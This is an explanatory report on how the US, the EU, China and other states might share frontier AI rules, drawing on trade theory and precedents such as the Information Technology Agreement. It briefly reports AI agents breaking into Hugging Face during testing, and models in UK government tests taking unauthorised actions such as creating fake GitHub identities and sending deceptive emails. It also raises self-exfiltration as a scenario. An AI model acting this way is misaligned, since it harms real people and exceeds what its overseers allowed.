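# Coordinating frontier AI rules among the US, the EU, China and others: sequencing, leadership and reciprocity

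## Frontier AI rules, the blocs that make them, and the trade terms needed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models, and people use them in nearly every country. Governments have begun to write rules for them. The United States, the European Union and China are each a bloc, meaning a state or group of states that makes AI rules as one unit. Each has so far taken its own approach, and no treaty binds all three to common rules.

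Rival blocs have a long record of agreeing on common trade rules. Since the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, governments have lowered tariffs through agreements among a few partners and, at the same time, through negotiations open to every member. The United States led this process in the early decades, but its leadership was less clear later. Much of the theory about how states come to share rules, and many of the precedents, come from this history.

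### What the blocs could share

Proposals for common rules mostly concern four things. Testing before release checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority when a model causes serious harm or escapes the developer's control. Security rules protect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let whoever holds them run the model) against theft, and keep the model within authorized systems. Limits on training or use go furthest. A government may forbid certain uses, or cap or pause the training of models above some size.

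These rules differ in how much trust they require. A state can share an incident report without letting foreigners into its laboratories. A limit on training requires more trust, because each side would want proof that the other was not training in secret.

The argument for sharing any frontier AI rules across countries is that a model can cause harm outside the country where a company trained it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers exchange models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

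### The EU: a statute with powers behind it

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers.

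The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models before release, restrict their market access and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). However, developers do not need a licence under the Act to release a model, and the Commission intervenes only if it decides to.

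The Commission has intervened gently. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many safety incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter signed by researchers and members of the European Parliament, among others, three civil society groups asked EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, market removal and fines. They also complained that the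 most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two more provisions that began to apply on 2 December. One bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The other ends a grace period for older systems that do not yet mark their output in machine-readable form. Both concern content more than frontier capability. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that introduced them, also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

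### The United States: voluntary in Washington, binding in some states

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. The federal government has two voluntary arrangements with the companies instead.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a US arrangement under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) noted that this could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Officials presented the framework to leading companies in August and declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the process, that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These include the Chinese releases that worry Washington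 most.

The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a single page that the president signed with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control the companies promised: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. The accord has no enforcement mechanism; President Trump described it as "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will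 coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

Binding rules come from the states, and Pillsbury (2026) singles out New York and California for passing laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties.

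The administration has tried to hold back such laws. A December 2025 order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah senator that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Congress may now give states more room. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is changing with the majority. The original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. An outline that Representative Lori Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy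 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

This makes the United States an awkward partner for a foreign negotiator. The president negotiates for the whole country, but nobody can enforce his pledges, and the enforceable duties are set by states he does not control. The country does act as a single bloc on exports. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, as Lau and colleagues also report.

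### China: binding at home, and now at the border

China adopted binding rules on generative AI before the US and the EU did. Its 2023 Interim Measures require a company whose public AI service could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Enforcement intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling duty, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

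Most of this law governs what a service may show to the public. The dangers that Western proposals for frontier rules focus on, such as cyberattack or loss of control, are a smaller part of it, although that is changing. In July the authorities started work on a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the concerns behind the benchmark.

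China has probably made the largest change of the three blocs since October. On 16 October its Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. The draft was open for comment for a month, but one requirement applied immediately. Until the revised list takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this interim requirement.

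The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who gave safety reasons for the controls, saying they would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk instead links the draft to China's use of the same list in recent years to gather technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing. Either motive would produce much the same text, so the text alone can't show which one matters more. China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and agreed in September to a dialogue on AI with the United States.

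### The UK, and the trouble with the word "frontier"

The UK has no statute for frontier models and has relied on testing them by agreement with developers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July with internet access on and key safety filters off. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including fake identities on the software platform GitHub and deceptive emails. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19. A testing rule can therefore do harm if no security rule covers the test environment.

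Two blocs would have to agree on which models a rule covers before they could share it, and at present they measure different things.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Models or developers it reaches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | In force | Presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Text of the AI Act |
| California's frontier law | In force | Developers training above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Text of the law |
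| US pre-release access | Voluntary, unpublished | Closed models at the state of the art that pose a national-security risk; the director of the National Security Agency decides, and the benchmark may be classified | Nolan |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Developers training above 10^26 operations | Broadband Breakfast |
| China's export list | Draft, with registration in force | Models trained on "important data" with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage | The Straits Times |

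Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is large enough to fall under the Chinese draft, though the draft promises streamlined licensing for open-source technology. The American framework seems not to cover it because its weights are open. The EU's heavier duties would apply if its training exceeded 10^25 operations and Moonshot offered it in Europe.

### The trade terms, with bicycles

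Take three countries, A, B and C. A makes no bicycles and charges a 20% tariff on every one it imports. C's makers sell a bicycle for $90 and B's for $100. With the tariff, C's bicycle costs $108 in A's shops and B's costs $120, so A buys from C.

A trade concession is a promise to lower a trade barrier, usually in return for something. For example, country A might cut its bicycle tariff to 10% for country B, and B might cut its tariff on A's wine. If each may withdraw its cut when the other does, the exchange rests on specific reciprocity. Under diffuse reciprocity, A keeps its tariffs low without matching individual cuts, because it expects the members of a trade agreement as a group to keep theirs low over the years.

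The nondiscrimination rule, which trade lawyers call the most-favoured-nation rule, requires A to treat every member as well as it treats any other. Because A promised B a tariff of 10%, it must also charge C 10%. C's bicycle now costs $99 and B's costs $110, so A keeps buying from C, which benefits from the deal without conceding anything in return.

GATT permits regional agreements as an exception, letting members favour one another if they free substantially all the trade between them and do not raise barriers against the rest. Suppose that A and B had gone straight from 20% to zero for each other and left C at 20%. B's bicycle would cost $100 in A and C's $108, so shoppers would switch to B, although C makes bicycles more cheaply. Economists call this trade diversion. C, as an outsider, would lose its sales. A would also lose, because its shoppers would save $8 on each bicycle but its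 treasury would give up $18 in tariff.

A partial agreement is an agreement among only some states. It may be a regional agreement, a club of like-minded states on different continents, or a plurilateral agreement, which covers one subject and includes only those members of a larger organisation that choose to join.

In a global round, all the members of a system negotiate at once and settle many concessions together. This can produce deals that no two members could reach on their own. If A wants B to cut its wine tariff, B wants C to cut its machinery tariff, and C wants A to cut its bicycle tariff, no two of them can make a trade, but all three can. However, where a round needs everyone's consent, one unwilling member can hold up the whole package.

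The terms apply fairly well to AI. The EU would be making a concession if it accepted British safety tests in place of its own. A nondiscrimination rule would then require it to accept equally good Chinese tests too, whereas a partial agreement with the UK alone would let it refuse them, and a Chinese developer would have to pay for testing twice. The comparison with trade is weaker in one respect, because a partial agreement on AI can help outsiders even as it burdens them. If the agreement made British and European models less likely to escape or attack, China would also be safer without having signed anything.

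### Why a rule that helps everyone may still fail

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if both had. Suppose each bloc that tests loses 4 points in money and delay but makes both blocs 3 points safer.

- If both blocs test, each comes out 2 points ahead (3 + 3 − 4).
- If only the first tests, it loses 1 point and the second gains 3.
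- If only the second tests, it loses 1 point and the first gains 3.
- If neither tests, both get nothing.

Each bloc is always 1 point better off skipping the tests, so both skip them and miss out on the 2 points each could have had.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose that a point next year is worth a fraction δ of a point today, and that if one bloc ever skips its tests, the other stops testing for good. Keeping to the rule is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) points, while breaking it earns 3 points once and nothing afterwards. A bloc therefore does at least as well by keeping to the rule whenever δ is at least one third. This assumes that each bloc can see whether the other tests, which is a large assumption for models inside a company's data centre.

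The dilemma would also disappear if each bloc gained 5 points from its own testing and lost 4 by doing it. Each would then test whatever the others did, and nobody would need an agreement. All these numbers are invented, and much of the dispute over frontier AI is about what the real values are.

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying, so that each state is tempted to let others pay for it. Take a shared laboratory that designs tests for dangerous abilities and publishes them:

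- The laboratory costs 10 points a year to run.
- Each of five states gains 4 points from it, whether it pays or not.
- Together they gain 20 points, but a state that paid alone would lose 6.
- If one of them were so large that it gained 12, it would pay the whole bill and the rest would benefit for nothing.

The large state in the last line is a leader, meaning a state that bears a disproportionate share of the burden of setting up or keeping common rules. A hegemon is a state much larger or more capable than every other. A dominant state also ranks first, but by a smaller margin, and the burden of leading may exceed what it gains. A bloc can deny outsiders some benefits of AI rules, such as access to its market or its test results, so these benefits are not public goods and the bloc can use them to bargain.

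### The positions and the disputes

People hold five competing positions on how states should come to share frontier AI rules. The first group would start with a partial agreement among willing states and widen it later. The second would negotiate with all states from the start, as in a global round of talks. The third thinks a leader must supply the rules and carry much of the burden. The fourth thinks blocs can hold one another to a bargain through reciprocity, without a leader. The fifth would keep rules national for now and sign nothing binding. These groups disagree on three points: whether partial agreements lead to global ones or replace them, whether rules need a leader to begin and to last, and what changes when a third bloc, chiefly the EU, is large enough to alter what the two strongest can agree or enforce.

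## The case for starting with some states and widening later

A few governments that already want frontier AI rules can agree on more, and sooner, than nearly two hundred can. Supporters of a partial agreement expect it to reduce some of the risk immediately and to draw in more members by making it less attractive to stay out.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that global coordination is unrealistic for now. Rival states are reluctant to share their assessments of the dangers, and both states and companies have reasons to hide what their models can do. Mengesha would therefore start within one country, between two countries, or among a group of companies. Mengesha prefers starting now with an imperfect arrangement to waiting for a perfect one, because institutions learn by operating.

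None of this explains why the states left out would ever join. Trade theory offers a mechanism.

### How one pact leads to the next

The economist Richard Baldwin proposed the domino theory in 1993. In *Contagious FTAs*, he and Jaimovich summarise it as the claim that a free trade agreement between some countries leads others to sign agreements they had previously avoided. The bicycle example shows how this can happen.

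1. A and B free trade with each other but not with C, and the resulting trade diversion moves A's shoppers from C's bicycles to B's.
2. C's bicycle makers lose sales. Before the pact they had little reason to campaign for free trade with A, because they were selling there anyway.
3. They press C's government to join. C's wine growers still object, since joining would expose them to A's wine, but the exporters now have more at stake and may win the argument.
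4. Once C has joined, exporters in a fourth country are at a disadvantage in three markets instead of two, and they start to press their own government.

Suppose a country that stays out of the pact loses 3 points for every market inside it, and its government joins once this loss exceeds the political damage from opening its own market. That damage is 5 points for C, 8 for D, 11 for E and 20 for F.

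| Members | Cost of staying out | Next country's cost of joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | C: 5 | C joins |
| A, B, C | 9 | D: 8 | D joins |
| A, B, C, D | 12 | E: 11 | E joins |
| A, B, C, D, E | 15 | F: 20 | F stays out |

D and E would have refused to join at the start, but they join later because others already have. F never joins, and the process stops there because no other state is left whose joining would make staying out worse for F.

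The process can also stop if the members refuse to admit anyone else. B's bicycle makers profit from A's tariff on C's bicycles, so they would rather keep C out.

Some evidence suggests that trade pacts spread in this way. Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, built an index of how strongly each agreement should affect countries outside it and tested it alongside political, economic and geographical explanations. They found contagion across a range of statistical methods and samples. However, their result concerns the signing of further agreements, and many separate pacts do not amount to a single set of rules.

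Baldwin (2006), in *Multilateralising Regionalism*, gave a reason the pacts might merge. A company that makes parts in several countries must satisfy different rules under each pact, so it has an interest in lobbying for a single set. AI developers are in a similar position, and the American technology industry already asks Congress for a single rulebook to replace differing state laws. But a company lobbying for a single set of rules will usually prefer a weak one.

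For the domino mechanism to work for AI, the pact must also offer members something it can withhold from outsiders, such as market access. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, distinguishes policies that a state can aim at particular countries, such as tariffs, from policies that affect everyone alike, such as those on emissions of gases that damage the ozone layer. Policies that make models safer are mostly of the second kind because they protect outsiders too, so a pact on safety alone would give Chinese companies no reason to press for entry.

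### Why begin with the states that want the most

Supporters also claim that starting small produces better rules. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observed that most international organisations begin with few members and grow. They argued that this can be a rational design, because an organisation that starts with committed states tends to end up with deeper cooperation, meaning that it requires more of its members.

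Gilligan explains the reasoning with eleven states that must settle on one level of pollution. The same reasoning applies to how many weeks a developer must test a model before release. Suppose state 1 wants 11 weeks, state 2 wants 10, and so on down to state 11, which wants one. If all eleven vote and a simple majority decides, the outcome is the 6 weeks that the middle state wants. If only states 1 to 5 form the agreement, the middle state is state 3 and the outcome is 9 weeks.

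The founders can then admit other states as they come to accept stricter rules. A voting rule gives some protection if the founders admit a few too early. Downs and his co-authors assumed that decisions need a two-thirds majority. Suppose states 6, 7 and 8 join the five founders and all want a shorter test. States 4 and 5 would also like it a little shorter, which makes five votes out of eight, one fewer than they need. If state 9 joined too, they would have six votes out of nine and could shorten the test. The founders therefore have to control the pace of admission as well as the entry terms.

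Gilligan objects that the argument holds only if every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant state can join with a modest one, and the others need not lower theirs. He points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting gases, which came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. These members accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main gases, and they did not all have to reach the same level of use. Gilligan concludes that, for problems of this sort, leaving states out loses their cooperation without deepening the agreement.

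Which of them is right about AI depends on the kind of rule. If Japan agrees to accept any model that has passed a test in another member country, developers will go to the country with the easiest test, so all members need the same minimum standard. That favours starting with a small group of strict founders. But members of a shared testing laboratory could pay different amounts without weakening it, so Gilligan's advice seems better in that case.

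### The Information Technology Agreement

The most encouraging precedent is the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) of 1996, which abolished tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and similar goods. It began with talks led by the largest traders (the United States, Canada, Japan and the EU), though they disagreed about which products to include, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996).

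The United States then sought support from APEC, a forum of economies around the Pacific. Malaysia led a group that opposed a strict deadline, arguing that high-technology firms in poorer countries might go out of business if tariffs disappeared too soon, according to RCR Wireless' *Clinton Gains Support to End Telecom Tariffs by Turn of Century*. In a compromise declaration on 25 November, the leaders called for an agreement that would "substantially eliminate tariffs by the year 2000" while recognising "the need for flexibility" (APEC, 1996). According to the Los Angeles Times' *APEC Nations Endorse Cuts in Tariffs by 2000*, the United States hoped to use this endorsement three weeks later, when the 124 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) met in Singapore.

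Starting with some states and widening later worked for tariff cuts on information technology products. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products*, dated 13 December 1996, lists 14 parties with "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in the products. (The usual count of 29 participants treats the 15 members of the European Communities separately and adds Liechtenstein, for which Switzerland signed.) The parties did not have to cut tariffs immediately. Under the declaration's annex, as quoted in a later APEC workshop presentation, the cuts would go ahead only if participants with approximately 90% of the trade had accepted by 1 April 1997.

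Enough of them did. The WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997) records 25 approved schedules, each a participant's list of promised cuts, covering more than 92% of the trade. Participants made the first cuts on 1 July 1997. The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1997), put the trade covered at nearly $600 billion and said that industry had driven the agreement.

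Membership then widened, as supporters of partial agreements would hope. China joined in 2003, having promised to do so when it entered the WTO. The WTO (2012) counted 74 participants, most of them developing economies. By 2020 there were 82, accounting for about 97% of the trade, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page. In 2015 more than 50 members extended the agreement to another 201 products.

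The ITA did not grow by the domino mechanism, though. Its participants apply the zero tariff to imports from every WTO member, as nondiscrimination requires, so the agreement diverts no trade and does not disadvantage outsiders' exporters. But this also meant that a government could keep its own tariffs and still benefit from everyone else's cuts. The 90% condition dealt with this by assuring each participant that nearly all the other large traders would cut too. The countries left outside traded too little in these goods for their free-riding to matter much.

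Chochua, Lake and Willmann (2026), in *Plurilateral Trade Agreements*, help to explain why an open agreement of this kind can make progress when exclusive pacts cannot. They modelled three countries whose governments think several moves ahead before signing or leaving an agreement. In their model, exclusive pacts stop spreading when members want to keep a rival out, or when an outsider prefers to benefit from the others' tariff cuts without making its own. An agreement in one sector, open to anyone and applied to everyone, then produces further cuts and leaves the existing pacts in place. They assume every country makes its own varieties of that sector's goods and sells them to the rest. Frontier AI is much more concentrated, so most countries would have little to sell under such an agreement.

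The ITA is therefore a precedent for starting with a few states only if those states make up most of the market. If an AI agreement had to cover 90% of the computing power used to train frontier models, it could not start without the United States, and probably not without China. It would also lack much of the industry support that the ITA had, because computer makers wanted lower tariffs, whereas AI developers have mixed feelings about mandatory tests.

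### Designs for frontier AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, makes the proposal closest to the domino mechanism. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify jurisdictions whose own regulators enforce them, leaving those regulators to supervise the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Aviation has a somewhat similar system, in which an international body audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from states that fall short.

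This approach is attractive because members would enforce the rules through their own customs and export laws, so the organisation would need few powers of its own. Each new member would also make the certificate worth more. But the import ban looks hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. The developer of an open-weight model may not need access to the club's market, since people there can download the model for free. The ban would also treat WTO members differently according to where they make their goods, so the club would probably have to defend it under trade law's exceptions for security or public safety.

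Trade agreements offer a slower route with less confrontation. In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, Kushe and Mugdha (2025) consider a global AI treaty improbable and suggest that countries try out rules "one bilateral agreement at a time". They say the first stand-alone article on AI was in the Australia–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement of 2020. An agreement between China and Mauritius, signed the year before, had mentioned AI only in passing. They count 18 agreements with some provision on AI, and cite a WTO finding that only 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements have an explicit AI provision.

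Nearly all these provisions commit the parties only to try. Kushe and Mugdha would attach a timetable for turning them into binding duties and set up a standing committee, with power to update technical annexes and carry out joint audits where necessary. Two of their proposals bear directly on frontier models:

- Each party would have to notify the others of AI safety incidents that may cross borders.
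- A party planning new export controls on chips would have to give advance notice, except in a security emergency.

They also want to clarify a rule in many digital trade chapters that forbids governments from demanding a company's source code but does not mention model weights or safety documents. A company could try to use such a clause to resist an inspection, so a carelessly drafted agreement might obstruct the AI rules it was meant to support.

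Loosely worded commitments can become binding over time. In their 2007 trade agreement, the United States and South Korea promised only to try to avoid unnecessary barriers to data flows. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2016, made the free flow of business data a binding duty with exceptions. That change took nine years, and most exporters of digital services wanted it. Safety duties have less commercial support, and 18 loosely worded provisions are weak evidence that they will become binding in the same way.

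Countries with similar interests may also harmonise their rules in clubs, because of a trade-off that Lancieri (2025) describes in *AI regulation*. If countries regulate separately, companies face conflicting rules, but if they leave gaps, companies move to the most lenient place. Lancieri also expects competition for leadership in AI to push countries towards isolation, which suggests that even a like-minded club would be hard to hold together.

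Some advocates prefer to start with regional groups. Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise, writing in the Diplomatic Courier in April 2026, argues that bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are better placed than global forums to build trust and reduce the cost of compliance. Her argument is mainly about investment and market size. Developers in Southeast Asia train few frontier models, so common rules there could help local firms considerably while doing little to reduce the dangers of the most capable systems.

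Mengesha's own proposal would require the least of its members. A public authority would keep a register of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as a cloud company relying on the developer to raise the alarm while the developer expects the cloud company to notice first.

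Countries could set up such registers separately and connect them later. Mengesha therefore asks for interoperability, meaning procedures that are compatible without being identical. Two countries might keep their own reporting forms but use the same scale of severity. Mengesha accepts that organisations may file plans they have no capacity or intention to carry out. To discourage this, the authority could require a bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act.

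### If the most important state stays out

In the table above, F never joined. If F trains the most dangerous models, the five members may have agreed on excellent rules and removed very little of the risk. This is a bigger danger for AI than it was for computer tariffs, because so few countries have leading developers. A club of the EU, the UK, Japan and Canada would leave out most of those developers.

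Supporters can answer that a club of states can apply its rules to foreign developers that sell in its market. The EU's duties already apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. But a developer can cause harm with a model it has not put on sale anywhere. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing tests.

Mengesha instead argues that even partial coordination lets the willing participants know what to expect of one another. The argument is persuasive for incident reports and emergency plans. If the UK and Japan agree to warn each other of incidents within a day, both are better off whatever China does. The argument is much less persuasive for limits on training, because outsiders would overtake the members who held back, and those members would soon want to leave.

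The remaining answer is to bring in the largest players first, as the ITA did. This conflicts with the advice of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who would begin with the most committed. In 1996 the largest traders in computers were also the ones pressing for an agreement, so nobody had to choose. On frontier AI, the EU has gone furthest in placing binding duties on developers, while the United States and China train most of the models. The most willing states and the most important ones are now largely different, which is probably the most serious weakness in the case for starting small.

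### If the founders' rules suit only the founders

Founding states write rules that suit their own circumstances. The largest traders shaped the ITA's product list, and Malaysia complained in 1996 that the timetable suited countries whose firms were already strong. The participants responded by giving some developing countries until as late as 2005 to remove tariffs on sensitive products. India joined in 1997 but later blamed the agreement for damaging its electronics industry and stayed out of the 2015 expansion.

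An AI club could repeat the mistake. If its founders wrote tests for closed models that run on a company's own servers, Chinese developers who publish their weights might have no way to comply. A poorer country might accept the standards but lack the specialists to run a regulator that could earn a certificate. Kushe and Mugdha worry that trade agreements could widen the gap between countries that develop AI and those that only use it, and they propose that richer partners share datasets and testing tools.

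Founders can also offer latecomers lighter duties, as Gilligan's argument would suggest, or settle for compatible procedures, as Mengesha proposes. Both make joining easier, but founders who loosen an agreement for each new member may end up with the same best-effort wording found throughout the trade agreements. Extra time seems a better concession than a lower standard, since it keeps the founders' rule intact and gives the newcomer a deadline for meeting it.

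China's experience with the ITA suggests a limit to this. It accepted an agreement others had written because it badly wanted to enter the WTO, and no AI club has anything comparable to offer. By the time of the expansion talks, China was a major electronics exporter, and it bargained hard over which products to leave out. The talks stalled until it reached an understanding with the United States in November 2014. China now trains some of the world's best AI models, so it is in a similar position and is unlikely to sign AI rules it had no part in writing.

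## The case for negotiating with all states from the start

If China is unlikely to sign AI rules it had no part in writing, one answer is to let all states help write them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this case to governments in Geneva in July 2026. According to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. He warned that a patchwork of incompatible rules would raise costs and protect no one.

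Negotiating with all states also leaves developers fewer places to escape the rules. But the best-developed arguments for starting with global negotiations come from trade economists, who worried that partial agreements might make a larger one less likely.

### How a pact can become an obstacle

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked in *The World Trading System at Risk* (1991) whether regional trade pacts would be building blocks or stumbling blocks on the way to global free trade, and he feared the latter. Governments have limited negotiators and political capital, and whatever they use on a regional pact they can't use on a global round. Once a pact exists, some companies also profit from keeping it small.

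The bicycle makers of country B are such companies. Once A and B trade freely, B's $100 bicycle competes in A with one from C that costs $108 after the tariff. B's makers can therefore charge $107 and still undercut it. On 100,000 bicycles a year, the extra $7 earns them $700,000. If A and B admitted C, its bicycle would sell for $90 and B's makers would lose the market. They wanted free trade with A before the pact, but now they have good reason to oppose extending it to C. A's shoppers would save $17 a bicycle if C joined, but that is too little for most of them to campaign over.

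Pravin Krishna formally modelled a version of this in 1998. According to Stoyanov and Yildiz's *Preferential versus Multilateral Trade Liberalization and the Role of Political Economy*, he found that if tariffs on outsiders stay fixed, a pact between two countries reduces their incentive to open up to a third. Stoyanov and Yildiz built their own model, in which governments also choose those tariffs and each of three countries has one company that lobbies its government. They compared what happens when countries may sign pacts that favour members with what happens when every tariff cut must apply to everyone.

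When the three governments are equally and moderately open to lobbying, allowing pacts between two of them prevents the global free trade they would otherwise have reached. Members of a pact also lower their tariffs on the third country, so each country would rather stay out and keep its own tariff while the other two sign.

But Stoyanov and Yildiz also found that pacts can help under some conditions. If one government is much more open to lobbying than the other two, and none is extremely open to it, that government may accept global free trade only because the others could otherwise sign a pact without it. This finding may seem the better guide to AI rules, since the US, the EU and China probably differ a good deal in how far they give way to their AI developers. But the threat of exclusion works only on a country that would suffer from it, and a country that trains the best models would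 suffer less than most.

Bhagwati's worry applies readily to AI. If the EU and the UK accepted only each other's safety tests, British and European companies would have a commercial reason to tell regulators that Chinese tests can't be trusted. Because the companies might be right, regulators would find it hard to tell an honest warning from a self-interested one.

### What balance and equal treatment achieve

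Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger's *An Economic Theory of GATT* (1999) offers an explanation for why governments need an agreement to stop them imposing tariffs, even though tariffs make their own shoppers pay more. When a large country taxes imports, foreign sellers cut their prices to keep some of their sales, so foreigners bear part of the cost.

In this version of the example with A, B and C, the price of a bicycle can vary. At a price of *p* dollars, A's shoppers buy 300 − 2*p* thousand bicycles a year. B and C each supply *q* − 50 thousand when their makers receive *q* dollars per bicycle. Without a tariff, the price settles at $100, and A buys 50,000 bicycles from each country.

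| A's tariff per bicycle | Shoppers in A pay | B's makers receive | C's makers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $20 on both | $110 | $90 | $90 |
| None on B, $20 on C | $105 | $105 | $85 |
| $10 on both | $105 | $95 | $95 |

If A puts a $20 tariff on each bicycle from B and C, its treasury collects $1.6 million on 80,000 bicycles and its shoppers lose $900,000, so A gains $700,000. B and C each lose $450,000, so the three together lose $200,000.

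B and C can likewise put a tariff on A's wine. If the figures for a case of wine mirror those for a bicycle, A loses $900,000 on wine, and B and C gain $350,000 each. With tariffs on both goods, A ends up $200,000 worse off than under free trade, and B and C each end up $100,000 worse off.

In a balanced exchange, A, B and C remove their tariffs together. A now pays foreign makers $100 for a bicycle instead of $90, but it also receives $100 for a case of wine instead of $90, so one case of wine still buys one bicycle. A can no longer make foreigners pay for its tariff, because if A kept it, B and C would keep theirs. Bagwell and Staiger claim that a balanced exchange removes the gain from shifting costs abroad, though they allow that A may still want a tariff for domestic reasons, such as protecting jobs.

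A nondiscrimination rule protects C against later deals between A and B. Suppose the talks had only brought A's tariff on bicycles down to $20, and C had cut its own tariff on wine in exchange. A then admits B's bicycles free in return for a further concession on wine. A has kept its promise to C, whose bicycles still face a $20 tariff. But B now sells more, the price in A drops, and C's makers receive $85 instead of $90. C loses about $188,000 a year of the gain it expected from the deal. Under a nondiscrimination rule, A would have to give C the same cut as B. If A lowered the tariff to $10 for both, makers in each country would receive $95.

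C doesn't get this benefit for nothing if B's side of the bargain is balanced too. If B abolishes its wine tariff in return for the $10 cut, the price A receives for wine also rises by $5. C then earns more on its bicycles but pays more for its wine. In Bagwell and Staiger's own model, where only relative prices matter, this leaves C no better or worse off. They concluded that pacts favouring their members generally undermine this protection.

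A country can shift costs abroad in AI by letting its developers skip precautions. It keeps the savings, while other countries bear part of the harm from any accident. A balanced exchange of commitments could work here much as it does for tariffs.

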